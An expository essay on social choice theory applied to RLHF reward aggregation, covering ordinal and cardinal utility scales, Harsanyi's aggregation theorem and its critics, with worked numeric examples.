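# Whether adding up individual reward models requires cardinal utilities

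## Scales of utility, reward models and the question of adding them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method of training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People called raters compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a developer fits a function called a reward model to their choices. The reward model assigns every response a number, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with high numbers.

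Raters often disagree, so the developer needs some way to combine their judgements. One option is to fit a separate reward model to each rater's choices and train the language model on a weighted sum of these models' outputs. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about adding up different people's utilities, the numbers that represent how much each person prefers an outcome or benefits from it. Much of that argument concerns what kind of number a utility is. The usual short answer is that a sum "requires cardinal utilities", but that phrase covers several different claims.

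### From comparisons to a weighted sum

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline as follows. A rater sees a prompt x and two candidate responses, y and y′, and marks the better one. The developer collects many such labels and fits a function r(x, y) so that the larger r(x, y) − r(x, y′) is, the more likely a rater is to choose y. The usual way to turn this difference into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve. Training then adjusts the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, to raise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

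If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability times exp(β·r(x, y)), where a higher β gives the reward more influence. The result therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as the order of the rewards. If one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e^(0.2β), so at a high β even a small gap can move a lot of probability.

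In the standard pipeline, developers pool all the comparisons and fit one reward function to them. Halpern and colleagues point out that this assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a shared truth. According to *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models rater by rater, naive pooling produces a function that fits the average rater but matches no individual one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistical aspects, lists several recent attempts to fit rewards to individual raters or subgroups instead.

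Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, go on to put the individual models back together. They estimate one reward function per rater, using features that all raters share because a single rater's comparisons may be too few to learn from. Then they merge the estimates into one reward and train one language model on it. The simplest of their merging rules is the plain average. Give the raters positive weights wᵢ, fixed in advance, and the rule becomes

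R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y),

where rᵢ is the individual reward model of rater i.

Some researchers look to welfare economics for a reason to add individual scores rather than multiply them or take the lowest. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on aligning language models with users whose preferences differ, draws on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to conclude that RLHF should maximise the expected sum of users' utilities.

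### Ordinal, cardinal and unit-comparable scales

Converting a table's length from 100 centimetres to about 39.4 inches changes the number but not the length. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines each scale of utility by the ways its numbers can be changed without losing information. A statement about utilities is meaningful on that scale only if none of these changes affects whether it is true.

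An ordinal scale records only rankings, so it permits any increasing transformation of the numbers, and a different one for each person. Suppose a rater scores responses A, B and C as 1, 0.6 and 0. On an ordinal scale, 100, 3 and 2 would be equally valid, since both sets rank A above B above C.

A cardinal scale permits only positive affine transformations, which replace u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These transformations preserve ratios of differences. In the rater's original numbers, the step from C to B is one and a half times the step from B to A, and this remains true for any permitted a and b. But a and b can still be chosen separately for each person, so the scale doesn't show whose steps are larger.

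Comparing utility differences between people requires unit comparability. This property allows each person's utility uᵢ to be replaced by auᵢ + bᵢ, where a is the same for everyone but bᵢ can vary. We can then say that rater 1 gains twice as much from a change as rater 2 loses, but not that rater 1 is better off than rater 2, because each rater's zero point is still arbitrary.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, distinguishes the scale within a person from the comparison between persons. A cardinal scale for one rater determines how that rater's own gains and losses compare, but scales derived from each rater separately do not determine how rater 1's unit compares with rater 2's. Cardinal scales alone are therefore not enough for combining preferences. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any method of combining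 rankings that meets a short list of modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the economist Amartya Sen with proving that the theorem still holds when the inputs are cardinal but cannot be compared between people.

### Which changes leave the ranking by the sum alone

Write uᵢ for rater i's numbers on a single prompt, keep the weights fixed, and replace every uᵢ by auᵢ + bᵢ. The new sum is

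Σᵢ wᵢ(auᵢ + bᵢ) = a Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ.

The last term is the same for every response and a is positive, so the responses stay in the same order. If each rater instead has a separate multiplier aᵢ, the new sum is, apart from a constant, Σᵢ (wᵢaᵢ)uᵢ, which is a sum with different weights. Doubling one rater's numbers therefore has the same effect as doubling that rater's weight. A developer who announces equal weights without explaining how the raters got their units has told us very little about how much each rater counts.

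Could some less regular change also be harmless? Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, prove a general result which implies that none is, for an unweighted sum and for continuous increasing changes. Two raters are enough to see why, and weights make no difference to the reasoning. Call the changes φ₁ and φ₂. Suppose rater 1 moves up by d/w₁ and rater 2 moves down by d/w₂. The weighted sum stays where it was, so if the ranking is to stay the same, the transformed sum has to stay where it was too:

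w₁[φ₁(s + d/w₁) − φ₁(s)] = w₂[φ₂(t) − φ₂(t − d/w₂)]

for all starting points s and t. The left side contains s but no t, and the right side contains t but no s, so neither side can depend on its starting point. Equal steps in u₁ must therefore become equal steps in φ₁(u₁) wherever they begin, and a continuous increasing function with that property is a straight line. The same holds for φ₂. Put in the slopes a₁ and a₂ and the equation reduces to a₁d = a₂d, so both raters have the same slope.

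The proof assumes that every combination of utilities is possible. With three responses and fixed utilities, a mild distortion may leave the order unchanged, but this is not guaranteed.

It fails in a very small case. Rater 1 gives A, B and C the values 1, 0.6 and 0. Rater 2 gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. With equal weights of 1, the totals under various changes are these:

| Change to the numbers | A | B | C | Highest total |
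|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | B |
| Square every number | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | A and C, tied |
| Multiply rater 1's numbers by 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | A |
| Multiply all numbers by 3, then add 5 to rater 2's | 8 | 8.6 | 8 | B |

Squaring is an increasing transformation of non-negative numbers, so rater 1 still ranks A over B over C, and rater 2 still ranks them the other way round. Yet B, the compromise that won before, now comes last. The original and squared numbers are equivalent on an ordinal scale, so the result must depend on information that ordinal data lack. B wins exactly when the raters' two values for it add up to more than 1, and the rankings don't determine whether they do. Tripling rater 1's numbers preserves everything that rater 1's own cardinal scale records, but it also makes A win.

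The difference carries through to the trained model. Suppose the starting model gives the three responses equal probability, β is 5 and training reaches the optimum. The trained model then produces B about 58 per cent of the time with the original numbers and about 11 per cent of the time with the squared numbers. The policy is slightly more sensitive than the ranking, because multiplying everyone's rewards by the same factor a leaves the order unchanged but affects the policy as if β had been multiplied by a. The developer would have to divide β by a to get the same model back.

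Engineers run into the problem of units even when the rewards do not come from human raters. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a language model on two automatic signals, a voting score between 0 and 1 and a measure of the model's certainty whose range depends on its vocabulary size. When the researchers combined the signals before normalising them, the certainty signal dominated the gradient (the direction in which training moves the model) by roughly a factor of ten, the voting score had almost no influence, and accuracy was lower. They therefore standardised each signal before adding. *PEBS* addresses a related problem among human raters by estimating an affine correction for each of them. Both remedies amount to choosing an aᵢ and a bᵢ, and the choice of aᵢ needs its own justification.

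Other researchers change the scale on purpose. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) says that several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, are commonly combined by a simple weighted average. Its method first transforms each reward so that an improvement counts for more where the reward is low, and the paper reports that this produces better-aligned models. Squaring does the opposite, making differences count for more where the numbers are high. Such results are good evidence that the shape of the scale affects the trained model, but they do not establish which shape is right for comparing people, since the rewards there represent qualities of a text.

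Still, the plain sum requires less of the reward scales than closely related rules do. Park and colleagues propose a family of merging rules, (1/α) log of the average of exp(αrᵢ), which becomes the plain average at α = 0 and approaches the lowest reward among the raters as α goes to minus infinity. For any other finite α, adding a constant to one rater's rewards works like changing that rater's weight, and multiplying everyone's rewards by a common factor works like changing α. Within that family, only the average gives a ranking that requires nothing beyond cardinal scales with a common unit. Blackorby and colleagues consider this an important advantage of the utilitarian sum over rules that add up transformed utilities.

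### What "requires cardinal utilities" can mean

Someone who says that the weighted sum requires cardinal utilities may mean that it must be built from cardinal data, that its result depends on a cardinal scale, or that the numbers must measure well-being. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Raters don't have to give scores or say how strongly they prefer one response to another, because a cardinal scale can be derived from purely ordinal data if the data are rich enough. A single pairwise label contains no information about strength of preference. Greaves describes how decision theory derives a cardinal scale from rankings. A person ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, as well as the outcomes themselves. If the ranking obeys certain axioms, it determines the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities up to a positive affine transformation.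 Reward modelling instead infers the size of the difference in reward from how often a rater chooses a response, using an assumption about noise.

The verdict depends on the scale. As the example with squared utilities showed, the winner can change when the numbers are replaced with others that preserve each rater's rankings. Even a cardinal scale for each rater is not enough, because the raters also need a common unit, as the example with tripled numbers showed. This doesn't imply that the raters must fill in a cardinal questionnaire, since how a scale is used doesn't determine how it must be obtained.

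A weighted sum will rank the responses whether its numbers represent pleasure, dispositions to choose or a language model's certainty about its own answer. Concluding that the top response does the raters the most good requires the further assumption that each rater's numbers measure how well things go for that rater. Blackorby and colleagues, who interpret utility as lifetime well-being, warn that it may differ from a person's actual preferences, because people can be irrational, altruistic or short of information. The gap may be even wider for raters. A rater can mark one medical answer as better than another because it is more accurate, while having no personal stake in it. A developer might reply that the sum only has to combine judgements, not measure well-being. That position is coherent, but it gives up any support for adding that rests on the value of people's well-being.

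Harsanyi's theorem starts only from rankings of lotteries that meet a few conditions, and shows that a sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represents the overall ranking. This seems to deal with all three claims at once, but Sen and the economist John Weymark doubt that it does, because those utilities are only one of many sets of numbers that fit a person's ranking of outcomes, and the theorem doesn't show that differences in these utilities measure differences in well-being.

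## What Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes and proves

The cardinal utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from a construction that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which turns a ranking of lotteries into a utility scale. Harsanyi applied it to each person and to society as a whole.

### From a ranking of gambles to a number

The construction works for any person whose ranking of lotteries obeys four axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give them in roughly this form:

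- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Independence: if P is better than Q, then a given chance of P, with R otherwise, is better than the same chance of Q, with R otherwise.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some other mixture of P and R is worse than Q.

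The construction also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is worth the same as the single lottery with the same overall chances.

Independence is the main assumption that makes the utilities cardinal. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee. Independence requires her to prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water, since the two gambles differ only in which hot drink she might get. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) used a slightly different set of axioms, taken from the economist Jacob Marschak. He called the one that corresponds to independence "decisive for cardinality as against mere ordinality".

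Suppose a rater likes response A most, response C least and B somewhere in between, and that A is assigned utility 1 and C utility 0. The utility of B can be found by offering the rater a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The rater takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and takes B when p is close to 0. The axioms guarantee exactly one value of p at which the rater is indifferent, and that value is the utility of B.

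A rater would rank the three responses the same way whether their utility for B were 0.6 or its square, 0.36. But given a choice between B and an even chance of A or C, a rater whose utility for B is 0.6 prefers B, while one whose utility is 0.36 prefers the gamble.

The utility of a lottery is also the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show this with fruit. Suppose bananas are the best fruit and coconuts the worst. An apple is worth the same as a gamble that gives a banana with probability *a* and otherwise a coconut, and a strawberry is worth the same as such a gamble with probability *s*. In an even gamble between an apple and a strawberry, independence lets us replace each fruit with the gamble that is worth the same, which leaves an overall probability of 0.5*a* + 0.5*s* of getting a banana. The utility of the even gamble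 is therefore 0.5*a* + 0.5*s*, which is its expected utility.

The choice of bananas and coconuts as endpoints was arbitrary. With other endpoints, every fruit gets a new number,

new utility = (new utility of banana − new utility of coconut) × old utility + new utility of coconut,

which is a positive affine transformation of the old one. The same reasoning extends the scale beyond its ends. If someone likes grapes more than bananas, and a banana is worth an 80 per cent chance of grapes with a coconut otherwise, then grapes have utility 1/0.8, or 1.25, on the old scale.

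Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, warn against a common misreading of this result, which overlooks that other numbers can represent the same ranking of lotteries. Cubing every lottery's expected utility, for instance, leaves the lotteries in the same order. But only positive affine transformations also keep each lottery's number equal to the expected value of its prizes' numbers. Sen and Weymark's objection starts from this point.

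Real people do not always satisfy the axioms. Harsanyi gave the example of people with a certain love of danger. To deal with such cases, he used the preferences that each person would show with perfect information and careful reasoning.

### The theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of n people and a set of outcomes. Each person ranks all lotteries over those outcomes, and one further ranking compares the lotteries as better or worse overall. Harsanyi took this overall ranking to express one individual's value judgements about social welfare, rather than the view of a group mind or the result of a voting procedure. Economists call that individual the social observer. Greaves prefers to read the individual rankings as what is better for each person and the further ranking as what is better overall, which makes no difference to the mathematics.

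The theorem assumes that every individual's ranking obeys the VNM axioms, that the observer's ranking does too, and that ex ante Pareto connects the individual rankings to the observer's. Mongin and Pivato divide the Pareto principle into two parts. Pareto indifference requires the observer to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Strict Pareto requires the observer to prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one individual does and none has the opposite preference.

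Now choose any VNM utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ for the individuals and any VNM utility function W for the observer. The theorem states that there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = w₁U₁(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p) + c.

With Pareto indifference alone, the same formula holds, but a weight can be zero or negative. Harsanyi used this version in his main text and added in a note that formally ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the theorem for artificial agents that serve several people or goals. He assumes only Pareto indifference so that an aggregate can go against a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent.

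### Why the observer has to add

The proof starts from the list of everyone's expected utilities. Suppose that two lotteries p and q give the same list, so that Uᵢ(p) = Uᵢ(q) for every person i. Then everyone is indifferent between them. Pareto indifference makes the observer indifferent as well, so W(p) = W(q). The observer's number for a lottery therefore depends on the list and on nothing else, and we can write

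W(p) = F(U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p))

for some function F. At this stage F could have any shape.

Next, mix the lotteries, taking p with probability λ and q otherwise. Person i's expected utility from the mixture is λUᵢ(p) + (1 − λ)Uᵢ(q). The observer's ranking obeys the axioms too, so W averages in the same way. If u is the list for p and v is the list for q, it follows that

F(λu + (1 − λ)v) = λF(u) + (1 − λ)F(v).

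A function with this property for all the lists that lotteries can produce has no curvature. It is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Strict Pareto also ensures that the weights can all be chosen to be positive. Suppose that person i prefers p to q and everyone else is indifferent. Strict Pareto puts p above q, so W(p) − W(q) = wᵢ(Uᵢ(p) − Uᵢ(q)) is positive, and wᵢ must be positive. If no such pair of lotteries exists for some members, for example because two members have identical preferences, several sets of weights fit the same W. Some of those sets may contain negative numbers, but a standard result about linear inequalities ensures that at least one set contains only positive weights.

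The mixture step rules out the obvious alternatives to addition. Suppose two outcomes give two people the utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1). An observer who multiplies utilities scores both outcomes 0. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. If the observer multiplies the expected utilities, the toss scores 0.25, so she ranks it above two outcomes she finds equally good, which independence forbids. If she instead takes the expectation of the product, the toss scores 0, while an outcome that gives each person 0.5 for certain scores 0.25. Both people are indifferent between the toss and that outcome, so she violates Pareto indifference. Ranking by the lowest utility fails in the same two ways.

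d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, follow a similar route in a more general setting, and they connect independence with the scales on which utilities can be compared. Mixing a lottery with a third one turns each person's utility uᵢ into λuᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ, where zᵢ is that person's utility from the third lottery. Unit comparability permits exactly this kind of change. They prove that an observer's ranking of utility lists obeys independence if and only if no change of that kind affects it.

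The premises can settle some questions that rankings of outcomes leave open. In the earlier table, one rater values A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. If these are VNM utilities, a coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5 to each rater, so both prefer B to the toss, and by ex ante Pareto B is better overall. An observer who considers A and C equally good must value the toss as much as either of them, so she has to rank B first. If both raters' utility for B were 0.36 instead, both would prefer the toss, and she would have to rank B last. The raters rank the three responses the same way in both cases, so the observer can tell the cases apart only by the raters' preferences between B and the toss.

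### Two people and some fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the same sum by exchanging gambles of equal value. In their example, they look for x, the moral utility of Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry. For simplicity, Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. Moral utility runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas.

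Compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann: apple; Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut; Bob: coconut |
| Second toss | Ann: apple; Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut; Bob: strawberry |

In either toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two tosses are equally good for each person, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good overall. The first toss has an expected moral utility of 0.5x, because one result has moral utility x and the other has 0.

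To value the second toss, start with the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Bob's coconut is certain, so the moral ranking has to follow Ann's, and for Ann the apple is worth a chance a of a banana. Let w be the moral utility of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Then apple-and-coconut is worth aw. Let v be the moral utility of giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. By the same reasoning, the result in which only Bob gets his preferred fruit is worth sv. The second toss is therefore worth 0.5aw + 0.5sv. Setting the two tosses equal gives

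x = aw + sv.

If a is 0.4, s is 0.7, and w and v are both 0.5, then x is 0.55. The weights w and v always add up to 1 on this scale, because the formula also has to give a moral utility of 1 when both people get bananas.

### What the weights leave open

In the fruit example, Ann's weight w is the observer's own judgement of how good it is for Ann to have the best fruit while Bob has the worst. The theorem limits that judgement only by requiring w and v to be positive. Suppose two observers satisfy every premise of the theorem, but one sets w at 0.5 and v at 0.5, while the other sets w at 0.8 and v at 0.2. They compare the apple and strawberry with an even chance of two bananas or two coconuts, which has moral utility 0.5. The apple and strawberry have moral utility 0.55 for the first observer, who prefers them to the gamble, and 0.46 for the second, who prefers the gamble.

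If we multiply Ann's utilities by 10, so that a banana is worth 10 and her apple goes from 0.4 to 4, her weight falls to a tenth of what it was and the moral ranking stays the same. The theorem starts with an observer's ranking, so the weights adjust to whatever units the utilities are in. A developer who adds up reward models chooses the weights first and derives the ranking from them, so tripling one rater's rewards can change the winner.

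The theorem's premises don't include any comparison of utilities between people, because each person ranks lotteries for themselves and the observer's ranking already includes the observer's trade-offs between people. As a result, the theorem doesn't supply equal weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always choose units with the weights built in, so that the formula becomes a plain sum. But this works for any weights. An observer who cares ten times as much about Ann as about anyone else can also write a plain sum, provided Ann's utilities are in units a tenth of the size.

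According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that each observer would arrive at a personal weighting of the individuals, and only later proposed choosing the utility functions so that the weights come out equal. They object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this choice, and regret that he abandoned his earlier view. Harsanyi also had another argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's preferences. The observer then ranks outcomes by the average of the members' utilities, which gives each of the n members a weight of 1/n. Mongin and Pivato reply that even these weights are meaningless until something fixes the units of the utilities.

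Once we have chosen all the units, an observer's ranking determines a single set of weights if the group meets a condition called Independent Prospects, which requires that for every person there is a pair of lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. The two raters above meet this condition. Rater 1 is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C, while rater 2 prefers B, valuing it at 0.6 and the gamble at 0.4. If we reverse the two chances, rater 2 is indifferent between B and the gamble, and rater 1 is not.

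Without B, the condition fails. On lotteries over A and C alone, whatever one rater gains the other loses, so U₂ = 1 − U₁. Weights of 2 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 3 and 2, because only the difference between the two weights matters. More generally, with m outcomes, at most m − 1 people can meet the condition. When a hundred raters judge four responses to a single prompt, no overall ranking of lotteries over those responses can determine the raters' individual weights. As d'Aspremont and Mongin note, Harsanyi relied on Independent Prospects in his proof, but later writers showed that the weighted sum can be derived without it.

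### Diamond's objection to independence

In a short comment on Harsanyi's article, the economist Peter Diamond disputed the premise that the observer's ranking obeys the VNM axioms (Diamond (1967), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*). Mongin and Pivato present his example using two people and a fair coin. One policy gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, however the coin lands. The other gives Ann 1 and Bob 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. With equal weights, both policies have an expected total of 1, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between them. Diamond thought the second policy was better because it gives Bob "a fair shake".

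Preferring the coin toss for its fairness conflicts with independence. If the observer considers (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, independence implies that a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either, so the fairness of the toss makes no difference. Ex ante Pareto does not settle the choice, since Ann prefers the first policy and Bob the second. Mongin and Pivato mention an everyday version by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather draw lots than hand the present to one of them.

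In 1975 Harsanyi gave two replies. First, he argued that a social observer should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, in which he included the axioms of expected utility. Sen answered that this begs the question, since the example tests whether those axioms belong to the ordinary standards. Second, Harsanyi argued that the two policies come after a "great lottery of life", which has already determined who is Ann and who is Bob. If we include that lottery, Bob already had an equal chance of being in Ann's position, and no reason remains to prefer the toss. Mongin and Pivato regard this as a sophisticated answer, but point out that Grant and colleagues (2010) found a way to resist it, by denying that lotteries over who one is should follow the same axioms as lotteries over what happens.

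The second reply relies on a draw that never took place, and it is hard to see why losing it should satisfy Bob if he thinks he deserves a real one. Diamond's example also contains a hidden assumption, which Sen noticed early on. Leaving Bob with 0 seems unfair because we take him to be worse off than Ann, who has 1. This compares their levels of utility, which unit comparability does not allow and a sum of utilities does not require.

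Someone who sides with Diamond can keep the first step of the proof and reject the second. The observer's number still depends only on the list of expected utilities, but F can be curved, so that (0.5, 0.5) is better than both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adopting a weaker theory of rational choice is not enough to justify preferring the toss, however. Mongin and Pivato show that the observer remains indifferent under the much weaker principle that two policies are equally good when their results are equally good however the coin lands.

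An egalitarian could give up ex ante Pareto instead. Mongin and Pivato describe two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, one person gets a utility of 9 and the other gets 81, and the coin decides who gets which. The second works the same way with 25 and 64. Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But an observer who adds up the square roots of the utilities gets 12 from the first and 13 from the second, whichever way the coin lands, so she prefers the second. She obeys the VNM axioms but overrules a unanimous preference. Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who tries to reduce inequality by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to VNM utilities before adding them must give up either ex ante Pareto or the VNM axioms for the observer.

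### When people disagree about probabilities

A lottery specifies the probabilities of its outcomes, so everyone who ranks it uses the same ones. In most real choices, the probabilities aren't given. Two people considering a medical treatment may disagree about how likely it is to work as well as about how much the cure is worth. The statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to such cases. In his theory, people rank prospects, which specify an outcome for each possible state of the world but not the states' probabilities. If a person's ranking obeys Savage's axioms, it determines both a utility function and personal probabilities.

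Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, proved that Harsanyi's result does not hold under this extension. The two-person version that Mongin and Pivato give assumes that both individuals and the observer obey Savage's axioms, that the Pareto principle holds, and that the two individuals agree about at least one pair of prospects. Under these assumptions, if the individuals' utility functions differ by more than a change of scale, their probabilities must be identical. So if the two differ in both values and beliefs, no ranking by the observer can meet all the conditions. Mongin found exceptions in larger groups when one person's probabilities or utilities are a combination of other people's.

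A case with two states shows why. Suppose Ann gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.4, and the observer weights their expected utilities equally. Ann's and Bob's utilities then get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in state 1, and 0.4 and 0.6 in state 2. But an observer who obeys Savage's axioms must use the same utility function for outcomes in both states, so the observer can't favour Ann's values in one state and Bob's in the other.

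Agreement between people can also be misleading in such cases. Mongin and Pivato keep the same probabilities and consider a prospect that gives Ann 20 in state 1 and −10 in state 2, and gives Bob −10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. The alternative gives both of them 0. Both prefer the prospect because each expects to gain 8, but they expect this only because each thinks the state in which they win is more likely. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. If the loss is 25 rather than 10, each still expects to gain 2, so ex ante Pareto requires preferring the prospect even though it lowers their combined utility by 5 in both states.

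One repair, by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), limits the Pareto principle to prospects that depend only on events to which everyone gives the same probability. This restores the weighted sum of utilities for outcomes, together with a weighted average of people's probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that the restricted principle can still support a bad bet. In their example, three states have probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ann privately learns that state 3 is not the true one, and Bob privately learns that state 1 is not. Ann is now about 96 per cent sure of state 1 and Bob of state 3, so both think a bet against state 2 is about 96 per cent likely to pay. The restricted principle therefore supports the bet, although anyone who combined their information would know that state 2 is the true one.

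Pitis applies the same caveat to artificial agents, noting that Harsanyi's theorem tacitly assumes the individuals and the aggregate share one set of probabilities. He suggests that a designer could justify this assumption by using the agent's own probabilities to work out what each person would ideally prefer. For raters, this would mean separating what they value from what they believe. Two raters may want the same thing for a patient but score a medical answer differently because one thinks the drug is dangerous and the other thinks it is safe. Their choices between two responses do not show whether they disagree about values or about the drug.

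## The Sen–Weymark objection and the replies to it

Sen and Weymark accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but deny that it supports classical utilitarianism. The theorem shows that if an observer accepts all its premises and everyone agrees about the probabilities, she ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities. Harsanyi concluded that such an observer is a utilitarian. But classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Francis Edgeworth held that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total well-being, and their doctrine did not involve lotteries.

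Sen and Weymark raise two objections, which *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) calls "Sen's point" and "Weymark's reminder". Sen doubts that the numbers being added measure welfare. Weymark doubts that the additive form is significant, since many other formulas fit the same ranking of lotteries.

### Sen's point: gambles and welfare

VNM utilities describe how a person ranks gambles. Sen saw no reason why the same numbers should also measure how well the person's life goes. In 1986 he complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be summed to give social welfare. He was discussing Harsanyi's impartial observer argument, but Fleurbaey and Mongin also apply the complaint to the aggregation theorem.

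Suppose, for example, that well-being has its own scale and that each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Each person is then indifferent between 4 units of well-being for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0, although the gamble is worth 8 units on average. The VNM axioms allow people to be averse to risk in their own well-being in this way.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome that gives two such people 5 units of well-being each with one that gives 10 units to one of them and none to the other. The total is 10 in both cases, so a classical utilitarian is indifferent. The sum of VNM utilities is about 4.47 for the equal outcome and 3.16 for the unequal one. An observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises and weights the two people equally therefore prefers the equal outcome. This makes her a prioritarian (someone who thinks a gain in well-being matters more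 when it goes to someone worse off) rather than a utilitarian.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism without a further premise. They still think it matters, because it links the right attitude toward inequality with the right attitude toward risk. The observer is a utilitarian if it is best for people to be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and a prioritarian if it is best for them to be averse to such risks. The missing premise is therefore a claim about risk, which the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis: one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as great.

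Broome himself finds this hypothesis implausible at first sight, because it implies that keeping what you have is no better for you than tossing a coin to double your well-being or lose it all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending it indirectly, by adding the principle that it makes no moral difference which person has which level of well-being. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that everyone's VNM utility depends on well-being in the same way, so everyone must have the same attitude to risk. If there can be only one attitude, risk neutrality looks like the least arbitrary choice. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it incredible that everyone must have the same attitude, and a critic could reject one of the premises for that reason.

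Harsanyi replied brusquely to Sen in 1977. He said Sen would have us choose policies by adding up VNM utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare, and mocked this as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who compares their exchanges, thinks Harsanyi clearly missed the point. Sen could agree that an observer who accepts the premises ranks policies by the sum of VNM utilities, and still ask whether the top-ranked policy produces the most welfare.

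### Weymark's reminder: the choice of formula

The second objection, which doesn't depend on any separate notion of welfare, is that the observer's ranking takes the form of a sum only because we chose to represent everyone by expected utilities. The VNM axioms describe a ranking of lotteries, and any increasing transformation of a person's expected utilities represents that ranking equally well. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore puts "weighted utilitarian" in quotation marks when he describes the rules Harsanyi derived. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, he concludes that the linearity of the observer's function has no significance, because "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

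To see what happens to the sum, let Uᵢ be person i's expected utility for a lottery, with the weights built into the units, and let W be the total. Now replace each Uᵢ by vᵢ = φᵢ(Uᵢ) and W by v = φ(W), where every φ is an increasing function. Since φᵢ⁻¹ turns vᵢ back into Uᵢ, the observer's new function is

v = φ(φ₁⁻¹(v₁) + … + φₙ⁻¹(vₙ)).

If every φ is a straight line, this is still a weighted sum of the vᵢ, plus a constant. Otherwise it usually isn't, but it still ranks all lotteries exactly as before.

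Applied to rewards, with the exponential function as every φ, the formula becomes a product, because exp(ln v₁ + ln v₂) = v₁v₂. Assume for now that two raters' rewards are their VNM utilities:

| | Response A | Response B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's reward | 2 | 1 | A |
| Rater 2's reward | 0 | 1.2 | B |
| Sum of the rewards | 2 | 2.2 | B |
| Exponential of rater 1's reward | 7.39 | 2.72 | A |
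| Exponential of rater 2's reward | 1 | 3.32 | B |
| Product of the exponentials | 7.39 | 9.03 | B |
| Sum of the exponentials | 8.39 | 6.04 | A |

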